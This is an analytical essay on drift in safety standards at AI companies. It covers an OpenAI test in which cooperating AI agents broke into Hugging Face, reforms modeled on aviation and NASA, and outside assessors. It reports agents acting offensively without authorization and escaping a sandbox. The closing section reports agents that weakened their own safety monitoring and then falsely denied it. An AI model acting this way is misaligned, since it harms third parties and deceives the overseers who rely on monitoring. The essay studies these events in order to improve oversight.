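OpenAI's tolerance of broken tasks is better documented. The company tries to fix them but says the size of its training runs makes it hard to ensure that every task is solvable. Staff therefore routinely worked with some impossible tasks, which led to both the first messages in May and much of the activity in July. There is no evidence that the share of broken tasks was growing, so the standard may have been low from the start rather than slipping over time.

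### An unfamiliar danger

One explanation, which does not assume any decline in standards, is that the staff faced something nobody had seen before. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorization, and says it designed the sandbox's controls for the threats it understood at the time.

According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, Epoch AI concluded that someone could have predicted an attack like the Hugging Face breach, though not its exact details. Several independent tests had already shown that leading models without their safety measures could find and exploit flaws in real software. The UK's AI Security Institute had also found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, could reliably take over simulated company networks that had no defenses. Hugging Face had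 defenses, so the real attack was harder than that test.

Cooperation between the agents was more of a surprise, but a team at OpenAI had already seen it in May. Unfamiliarity therefore explains the first weeks better than it explains the advice given on June 27.

It may also explain why the repairs in July were too narrow. At least some of the responders were security staff, not safety researchers, and their alerts came from a tool for detecting cyberattacks. Security staff who find an intruder normally close the entrance and cancel the stolen passwords, as OpenAI's did. A safety researcher might have asked what the model had learned from its time on the message board, and whether to keep training it. OpenAI admits that this kind of behavior doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident.

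Other companies had similar accidents at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both announced in the weeks after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Yang reports that Google disclosed a similar incident. It is unclear whether staff at those companies had seen earlier signals and failed to act on them, so the incidents cannot show whether OpenAI's handling of its warnings was unusual. They do suggest that part of the cause was common to the industry, either because models had become too capable for the companies' sandboxes to contain or because the companies had similar habits.

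### Secrecy, speed and normalization

Structural secrecy is the explanation best supported by the documents. According to OpenAI's timeline, a team knew about the message board in May and responders knew in June, but the leaders still did not know in July. The company has an obvious interest in saying that its leaders did not know. But the admission also reflects badly on it, and the narrow repairs are what one would expect from people who lacked the information.

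The two employees' warning did reach the executives, so structural secrecy cannot explain the executives' answer. They heard that monitoring was inadequate and gave the schedule as a reason to carry on, which is the best evidence that OpenAI knowingly traded safety for speed. According to Yang, Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, thinks OpenAI's security is about what one would expect from a laboratory that grew very fast and cared more about beating competitors than about strengthening its own systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and longtime critic, blames poor security and careless training, but adds that other AI companies are not much better.

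If the newspaper's account is accurate, the executives accepted a risk for the sake of speed, though they may have thought it was small. The emails do not show that any executive knew agents were escaping and chose to continue, as a gamble in the strong sense would require. The emails also have no known connection to the advice of June 27, which on-call staff gave. Those staff may have felt the same pressure, but OpenAI's timeline does not mention a release date in that decision.

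Production pressure best explains why the tests had so little monitoring. Structural secrecy and an unfamiliar danger explain why OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7 after closing only the routes it knew about. Normalization of deviance is most plausible for the June 27 decision, but it has the weakest evidence of the four explanations because it depends on why staff thought the activity was acceptable.

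Notes written by the on-call staff that day could show why they made the decision. If the staff wrote that agents had done this before without causing harm, the decision was normalization. If they wrote that the sandbox would hold, they misjudged a new danger, and if they wrote that the results were due by the end of the week, they yielded to schedule pressure. OpenAI has not published any such notes or said whether they exist.

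## Records and dissent inside the company

Any notes from June 27 would be useful because staff would have written them before they knew how the run would end. A company can keep such records for every release and give staff ways to object while a decision is still open. No AI company has published a trial of whether these practices prevent drift, so most of the evidence comes from aviation and spaceflight.

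### The original standard beside each decision

A company can keep a fixed reference by saving a dated copy of its original standard and attaching it to every release decision. For each requirement, staff enter three figures: what the original standard called for, what the company did last time, and what it proposes to do now. Whoever signs the decision has to explain any gap between the original standard and the proposal. Without the original figure, staff may never question a long run of small cuts.

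Anthropic's online archive of old policies supplies some of the material, but readers have to make the comparison themselves.

The method fails when tests change. If a company replaces an easy hacking test with a harder one, nobody can tell whether a score of 40 percent on the new test shows more or less hacking ability than 80 percent on the old one. Staff can partly solve this by giving the same model both tests before retiring the old one. But the two tests may measure somewhat different skills, and after several replacements, scores will be hard to compare with the original threshold.

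### Four releases in a waiver register

A waiver register is a single list of every requirement a company has decided to go ahead without meeting. Each entry gives the reason, the owner who has to fix the problem, and the date the waiver expires.

Suppose an imaginary company has two requirements. Outside experts must test each model for 20 working days before release, and software must monitor everything the company's own AI agents do. After four releases, the register looks like this:

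| Release | Requirement | Actual | Reason | Owner | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, January | 20 days of outside tests | 15 days | Testers got their accounts late | Head of testing | Release B |
| B, April | 20 days of outside tests | 12 days | 15 days was enough for A | Head of testing | Release C |
| B, April | 100% of agents' work monitored | 90% | Monitor can't read a new tool | Head of monitoring | June 30 |
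| C, July | 20 days of outside tests | 10 days | In line with recent releases | Head of testing | Release D |
| C, July | 100% of agents' work monitored | 90% | Repair delayed | Head of monitoring | September 30 |
| D, October | 20 days of outside tests | 8 days | In line with recent releases | None since the head of testing left | Next release |
| D, October | 100% of agents' work monitored | 80% | Two more tools the monitor can't read | Head of monitoring | December 31 |

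An executive who saw only the request for Release D would find it easy to approve. They would read that outside testing was two days shorter than last time, that a known gap in monitoring had grown, and that nothing had gone wrong since July.

An executive with the whole register would see that the company had missed its testing requirement on all four releases and was now 60 percent below it. The first waiver had a specific cause, late accounts, which somebody could fix. By July the only reason for a short test was that earlier tests had been short. Every waiver had expired without anyone fixing the testing problem, and nobody was now responsible for it. The executive would also see that the model with the least outside testing is the one whose agents do the most unmonitored work, two problems that belong to different departments.

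Even with a register, renewing waivers can become routine. NASA had paperwork for its seals, and Mulloy waived the same launch constraint for six flights in a row. An expiry date would not have stopped him from signing again. The company in the example could instead let the head of testing sign the first waiver but send any renewal to someone with no responsibility for the launch date. After a second renewal, the company would have to meet the requirement or change it openly. If eight days of testing are enough, it would have to say so and give its evidence.

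A register also contains only the departures that people notice and write down. The Bedford pilots never asked permission to skip their control checks, so a register would not have listed the skipped checks.

### How airlines observe normal flights

Airlines deal with this problem by observing ordinary flights on which nothing goes wrong. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer sits in the spare cockpit seat and notes what the crew do, including their errors and how they handle them. Crews can refuse to take part. The observer records no names, and the airline and the pilots' union agree beforehand that nobody will be punished for what the observer sees. The airline then looks for patterns across many flights, picks a few to work on, and repeats the audit some years later.

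Psychologists at the University of Texas developed the audit method with US airlines in the 1990s. The NTSB's figure for how often airline crews depart from procedure came from such audits. The true rate was probably higher, because the crews had an observer sitting behind them taking notes. Continental Airlines audited its crews in 1996 and again in 2000, and reported fewer errors with checklists and landing approaches the second time. The airline had changed its training in between, which may be how the audit helped, but without a comparison group nobody can separate the audit's effect from that of other changes in those years.

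Airlines also study data from the flight recorders of normal flights. Software flags any flight that goes outside set limits, for example by approaching the runway too fast, and analysts look for trends. In many programs, only a trusted colleague can identify the crew, and that person contacts them in confidence. Recorders cover every flight, so crews can't save their best behavior for the monitored ones, but analysts find only what they have told the software to look for. The business operators in the NBAA study all monitored their flight data, yet their crews often skipped part of the control check.

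An AI company could copy both methods. Its software could automatically log how long each test ran, on which version of the model, and how many runs were valid. For the rest, a colleague from another team could sit in on ordinary test work or pick 30 finished tests at random and compare them with the written procedure. If staff were skipping a step in one test out of ten, a sample of 30 would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one such test (1 − 0.9^30). The colleague should not report individuals to their managers, or staff will tidy up the records before anyone looks at them.

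### NASA's independent technical authority

Before both shuttle accidents, the people who decided which waivers to grant also had a schedule to keep. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements, be the only body able to waive them, and decide which events counted as anomalies. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the program's costs or schedule.

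NASA created the authority under its chief engineer and gave selected senior engineers the final decision on particular systems. In 2006 it began exercising much of that authority through the engineering departments at its centers. These departments were still separate from the program's managers, but they were closer to the daily work than the board had originally proposed.

The authority did not immediately solve the foam problem. On the first flight after Columbia, in July 2005, a large piece came off Discovery's tank and missed the shuttle. NASA stopped flying for almost a year to work on the tank.

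At the review for the next flight, in June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching because foam could still break off another part of the tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. He argued that a crew with a damaged shuttle could wait for rescue on the International Space Station, and that further delay would put more schedule pressure on later flights. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not appeal, partly because they agreed that the crew would have a refuge. Discovery launched on July 4 and returned safely.

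The safe landing doesn't show whether Griffin was right. The process was still much better than in January 1986, when the officials who made the final decision never heard that engineers had objected. Griffin knew who disagreed and why, and had to defend the decision publicly. But the authority did not make the final decision in this case, and part of Griffin's argument was about the schedule.

NASA flew the shuttle 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew. That record alone is compatible with a nearly 13 percent risk of losing the crew on each flight, so it can't show how much the authority helped. Any improvement could also have come from NASA's redesign of parts of the tank and its new inspections of the heat shield in orbit.

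### Evidence before each stage

A company can also change what happens when nobody knows whether a model is safe by dividing its release into stages and writing down, before the results arrive, what evidence would justify moving to the next stage. Without that evidence, the model stays at its current stage. Barkett and colleagues point out that a staged release gives little protection if the model moves forward by default and staff need proof of failure to stop it. They would also give the power to halt a release to people independent of those who can authorize it. Each new generation of models should need its own evidence, with earlier successes treated "as precedent rather than proof".

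OpenAI moved toward this approach in November 2026 with *Managing frontier AI risk*. The document introduced safety cases, which put the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. It also required a review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

The arrangement is too new to have much of a record. Relying only on the reviews between stages would also be a mistake, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, and a review before staff use would have come too late. The research stage needs its own evidence, such as evidence that a sandbox can contain a model this capable.

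Safety cases can also become less rigorous over time. The easiest way to write one is to copy the last one and change the numbers, and people who write an argument for safety tend to look for evidence that supports it. OpenAI could ask a second team to write the strongest case against release. This would take more staff time, but reviewers would no longer have to think of every objection themselves.

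### Written objections and written answers

Engineers at NASA and Thiokol wrote plenty of warnings about the seals, but they had no right to an answer.

Barkett and colleagues recommend a formal process for objections. Staff object in writing, the person responsible must answer in writing, and the objection goes to someone outside the management chain that is under pressure to release. NASA now has a similar procedure for formal dissent. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and take the document to higher management, if necessary as far as the head of the agency.

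Even a prompt answer may be useless. The two OpenAI employees who worried about monitoring got an answer from executives, but it was about the release schedule. A better rule would require the answer to address the danger itself. The executives would then have had to say whether the monitoring covered models in testing, what could happen if it didn't, and who accepted that risk. Someone reading the exchange after an alert on June 27 would have known that the gap in monitoring was real.

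Nobody objected at the end of the call before Challenger's launch, when Thiokol's managers had just overruled their own engineers. A company can also collect written views before a meeting, so that people can disagree without contradicting their bosses in front of a customer.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have channels for reporting breaches of their safety frameworks. Under Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff could anonymously report possible noncompliance to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to provide a route to the board if the report was about that officer. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, any employee can raise concerns about violations of the framework or how the company carries it out, and OpenAI commits to investigating those concerns.

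Such channels work best for clear violations. Someone who has grown used to a practice sees no violation to report, and someone who thinks the rules themselves have become too weak may not be sure the channel covers that concern. OpenAI's wording helps because it covers how the framework is carried out as well as breaches of it. Written objections can surface in a lawsuit, so managers may prefer to talk in person, and a team that receives 50 of them before every release will start sending stock answers.

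### Premortems

Written objections come only from people who are already worried, whereas a premortem requires everyone to look for problems. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method in a 2007 article. Before a release, the chair tells staff to imagine that a year has passed and the model has caused a disaster. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down how it happened. They take turns reading out their reasons, then trace each one back to decisions the company has made or is about to make. Finally, they choose which weaknesses to fix and who will fix them.

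The exercise makes it acceptable to criticize a plan, because everyone has been told to assume that the plan failed. Barkett and colleagues add that the exercise forces people to state how much risk they have been accepting without saying so. For Release D, somebody might imagine an agent copying confidential files for weeks without anyone noticing. Working backward from that failure, they would come to the 20 percent of work that the software didn't monitor, and then to the outside testers, who had eight days to test for that behavior.

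The evidence for premortems is modest. Klein and two colleagues found in a 2010 experiment that students who did a premortem on a plan for a flu outbreak lost more confidence in the plan than students who used other methods of criticism. This could help a team that has become too comfortable, but lower confidence doesn't necessarily mean better judgment, and the students weren't deciding whether to delay a real release. A team may also start listing the same disasters every time. It could notice this by keeping the lists and checking after each incident whether anyone had predicted it.

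### What departing staff have said

Most of these records stay inside the company. Outsiders often learn about its standards only when somebody leaves, so the exact statements of the best-known witnesses are worth checking.

| Person | Left | Statement about standards |
|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | OpenAI, February 2024 | Saw a pattern of rushed safety work to meet launch dates |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly |
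| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had come second to "shiny products" |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but feared that it would |

Barkett and colleagues think that several accounts by former staff describe standards slipping as release after release went well. Of the three people they name, Saunders comes closest to describing this, because he described something that happened repeatedly. Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, complained about the company's priorities. Kokotajlo mainly judged how OpenAI would behave in the future. Leike's and Kokotajlo's statements are consistent with normalization, but also with a company that knew the risks and chose speed, and neither describes anyone using an earlier success to justify a lower standard.

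Kokotajlo made one claim that others could check. He told the *New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 with users in India without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. One unapproved test doesn't show a trend, but a specific claim that the company confirmed is stronger evidence than a general complaint.

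Coxon trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote on leaving that "neither company is acting responsibly". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He also said that private companies should not make decisions about such powerful AI on their own.

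Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, then reported that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". The two statements are compatible, since Coxon may think that taking part in the race is irresponsible even for a company that follows all its own rules.

Coxon's testimony is therefore some evidence against drift at Anthropic. He had just publicly accused the company of gambling with people's lives, so he had little reason to protect it, and he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. But he had worked there for only four months. A newcomer is well placed to notice a gap between written rules and practice, but can't tell whether the gap was smaller two years earlier. Coxon also worked on training, so he may have seen little of the final safety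 tests. He still held shares in OpenAI, a competitor, although he criticized that company just as harshly.

### Who gets heard

People who leave a company over safety are more likely than their colleagues to be critical of its standards. Suppose 20 of a company's 200 safety employees think its standards have slipped, and ten of them resign and say so publicly. The 180 who disagree have nothing to announce, so the public hears ten accounts, all critical. The ten may be right even though most of their colleagues disagree, but outsiders can't use the number of resignations to estimate what most staff believe.

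Other pressures also keep critics quiet. Current staff could lose salaries, shares and friends. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter saying that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post: *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signers gave few details. That is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence, but confidentiality agreements would also make details hard to give, so the vagueness is weak evidence either way.

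Normalization makes the bias worse. Staff who have come to see a lower standard as normal will honestly report that nothing is wrong, whether they stay or leave. Departures can also shift the balance of opinion on a team even if nobody changes their mind. If four members of a ten-person team want longer tests and three of those four resign, support for longer tests falls from 40 percent to 14 percent. The next release will seem less controversial, and the manager may conclude that the problem has gone away.

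Employees sometimes voice alarm about AI publicly without quitting. AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence. But Hubinger was writing about the danger of the technology, and his comments do not show whether Anthropic's testing had become more or less strict.

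A company could get better evidence by anonymously surveying all safety staff after each release. It could ask the same few questions each time, such as whether they had finished the tests they planned and whether they would have approved the release themselves. Comparing the answers across releases would show any trend. The company could also ask departing staff the same questions.

### The October 2026 dismissals

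In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared a memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."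 Forlini reported that OpenAI did not disclose the specific violations.

The researchers gave a different account in posts on X and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents and had never shared the company's intellectual property.
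- Wang said the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She still had access from earlier recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it. She said she opened the message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Balesni called the firings pretextual. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also denied leaking a story to the press about models that would be harder to monitor.

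The public can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, which may be confidential, and METR declined to comment. Both the researchers and OpenAI have reputations to protect. OpenAI refers to clear policies, while the researchers say they followed the working norms of the time and that the company developed its rules for the investigation as it went along. Both accounts could be true if everyday practice had moved away from the written policy on sharing information. In that case, OpenAI would have enforced the original standard against people who had learned a looser one from their colleagues. The researchers' complaint that conduct "considered normal last month" had become grounds for dismissal fits this reading, although such a shift would not excuse a serious breach.

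A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets. Outside evaluators also depend on this, because a company that fears leaks will give them less access. But staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conduct is safe, and may avoid anything they think could get them dismissed, including legitimate contact with evaluators. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that they "could be next, without being told why". The letter also describes former colleagues as afraid to speak. Nobody has published figures on whether OpenAI's staff now report fewer concerns.

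The effect could be large even if each person becomes only somewhat more cautious. If five people notice the same problem and each independently has a 50 percent chance of reporting it, the company has a 97 percent chance of hearing about it. If fear lowers each person's chance to 10 percent, the company's chance falls to 41 percent. Managers would see fewer objections and might conclude that there were fewer problems. They could test this by comparing staff reports with audits and automatic logs. If the audits and logs show as many departures as before but staff report half as many, people have probably stopped speaking up.

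Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, and it signed an agreement with METR the following month. A dated rule stating what staff may share, with whom, and who must approve it first would protect both employees and the company's secrets. If OpenAI also gave dismissed employees written reasons, both sides in a later dispute could refer to the rule and the alleged breach instead of relying on their memories of a meeting.

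## Outside assessors, incident reports and disclosure laws

Insiders judge a new test period against the previous one because they remember it and it turned out well. An outside evaluator who wasn't there for earlier releases has little to compare the new period with except the written standard. Outsiders can also ask awkward questions without risking a promotion.

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing in *embedded assessors*, outside evaluators with staff-like access to a company's people, data and systems. New laws in the United States and Europe require AI companies to disclose more about their safety work.

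### What an outsider needs

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research (2026) argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that many risks depend on the procedures and habits around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to worrying behavior. Drift would happen in those procedures and habits, and questioning the finished model can't reveal it.

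An assessor who visits once can judge how good a company's practice is, but not whether it is getting better or worse. Suppose the assessor finds that software monitors 90 percent of what the company's agents do. If the figure was 80 percent a year ago, the company is improving, but if it was 99 percent, the unmonitored share has grown tenfold. To tell which, the assessor needs the earlier standard and records, or has to visit again later. METR's periodic assessments of whole companies, such as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, could be used to track such changes.

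An assessor who returns for every release may get used to the same gaps as the staff. Financial auditors have this problem too. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the lead partner on a US public company's audit must step aside after five years, though the company can keep the same audit firm. Organizations that assess AI could likewise rotate their staff while keeping the records from earlier assessments.

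Assessors also need to be free to publish. If they can report only to the company, they are in much the same position as its own safety team. If the company removes something from their report, they must at least be able to say so, or readers will assume there was nothing to find.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside assessors had much less freedom a year earlier. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing and to keep the contract terms confidential. Anthropic kept a veto over publication for longer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that included this veto. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

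The newer terms appear in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), and the assessors' own announcements.

| Assessor | Scope | What the company can remove | Delay or veto | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments by six staff with employee-like access | Certain sensitive information | No veto | No payment for its 2026 study of AI research; free tokens |
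| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert controls | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | OpenAI can ask for a delay | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then a planned study of monitoring | Confidential information | OpenAI can ask for a delay | OpenAI has given METR access and tokens |
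| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, studying how well OpenAI's alignment tests work | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | OpenAI can ask for a delay | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Confidential information | OpenAI can ask for a delay | A private company that OpenAI reportedly considered buying |

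Anthropic's terms are broader. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team has company equipment and a workspace. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can insist on some redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

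OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the agreements two months later gave assessors much less. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people it has not already approved.

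Conversation matters a great deal for finding drift, because a tester might mention that the team usually skips a step, though nobody would write it in a memo. Under Apollo's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, such a remark can appear in a report only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip, and a good assessor would look for a second source anyway. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as an essential part of the agreement.

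Transluce has a similar right, and it will report which access requests OpenAI declined. But it can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though the agents behind the Hugging Face breach were being tested, not used by customers. Its full findings on such models will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above the executives will see them.

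The principles that OpenAI set out in September included time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That delay makes sense for a security hole, which attackers could use as soon as they read about it. A company has no comparable reason to delay reporting that a test took eight days instead of 20, because attackers gain nothing from knowing that.

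Outsiders will probably learn the least from Goodfire's work. Goodfire studies models' inner workings and will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an outside check.

### METR's review of the August risk report

METR's study of AI research at Anthropic is the best available test of whether such access works. METR began it on August 12, two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, and finished on October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use.

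The team could compare the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with the private one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

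The difference between 1.97 and two is only 1.5 percent, but two was Anthropic's own threshold. Readers of the public report would have thought the company was safely below that threshold, when it privately thought it might have crossed it. The report left out this doubt, much as doubts about the O-rings never reached NASA headquarters. An assessor with only the published report could not have noticed the omission.

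METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but found that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was describing colleagues' research, went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Anthropic announced on November 10, five days after METR published, that it had met the threshold. Anthropic had seen METR's findings before publication to review them for redactions, so the assessment may have influenced the announcement, but neither organization has shown that it did.

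This was METR's second review of the subject. In May, METR (2026) had found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. By November, the evaluators had far more data with which to assess how the case had changed.

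Readers still have to take much of the answer on trust. Anthropic said its extensive redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say how much was missing, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's reason is a fair one for redacting details of how it trains models, but would be a poor one for redacting the length of a test or the number of waivers.

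The assessment's main number is also uncertain, since METR thought the true acceleration could be nearer 1.3 or 3. The assessment therefore did not prove Anthropic's estimate wrong, but it showed that an evaluator inside the company could find and publish something unwelcome.

### How the FAA came to depend on Boeing

One good result doesn't show that an outside assessor will stay independent. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified Boeing's aircraft for decades, mostly with good results, before the two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

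The FAA delegated checks to Boeing's employees because it lacked the staff and specialist knowledge to do them all itself. Delegation also saved time, and Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus had announced a more efficient rival. Boeing modified the old 737 instead of designing a new plane so that airlines could avoid costly simulator training for their pilots. Barkett and colleagues describe how trust between Boeing and the FAA gradually replaced independent verification. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled FAA engineers who raised concerns about the certification.

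The FAA's engineers also lacked current information. In March 2019 the *Seattle Times* reported that Boeing's safety analysis gave 0.6 degrees as the most that the new flight software could move the plane's horizontal tail at a time. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after test flights, but FAA engineers who had seen the original figure did not learn of the change until after the first crash, so they had been applying their written standard to an outdated design.

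AI assessors depend on developers even more than the FAA did. The FAA could refuse to certify a plane, whereas METR has no legal power to stop a model's release. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has close social ties to Anthropic's employees and keeps its access only as long as Anthropic allows. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside.

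METR's November findings, published after Gyges wrote, count against the claim that METR can't criticize Anthropic. The concern about access remains, because an assessor that hopes to return next year has a reason to choose milder words this year, even if nobody asks it to. If its wording became a little milder with each report, its own standard would drift.

Money creates a similar pressure. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it uses free tokens, which it could lose along with its access.

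Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who don't need a developer's cooperation or money and who can publish their own assessments. They would pattern these evaluators on the NTSB, which investigates accidents independently of both the FAA and the airlines and publishes its findings in full. But people learn to evaluate the most advanced models mainly by building them, so an agency that cut all ties with the companies might lack the necessary expertise.

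The assessors can already find weaknesses that matter for drift. In October 2026, for example, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. She thinks companies should have to fix the deficiencies that evaluators find. According to the same article, OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House that would make embedded evaluators compulsory. Under the bill, a company could not choose to remove its assessors, though it might still dispute what they could see.

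### Reporting near misses in aviation

Staff see all of the work, including what happens when assessors are absent. After a crash that another airline could have helped prevent, aviation found a way to collect what its staff see. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

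The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the following year. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send their reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts there remove identifying details before adding reports to a public database, and they send alerts about urgent hazards. The FAA generally waives the penalty for people who report their unintentional violations within ten days, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

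The reporting system collects accounts of departures from procedure that ended well, written by people who still thought them worth mentioning. Organizations tend to lose these accounts. The reports are less useful for measuring how often a mistake happens, because if they double, pilots may be making the mistake twice as often or may just be more willing to admit it. People who have stopped noticing a departure will not report it, so airlines also observe normal flights.

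AI has no industry-wide equivalent. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published descriptions of 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it added two recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News reported, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

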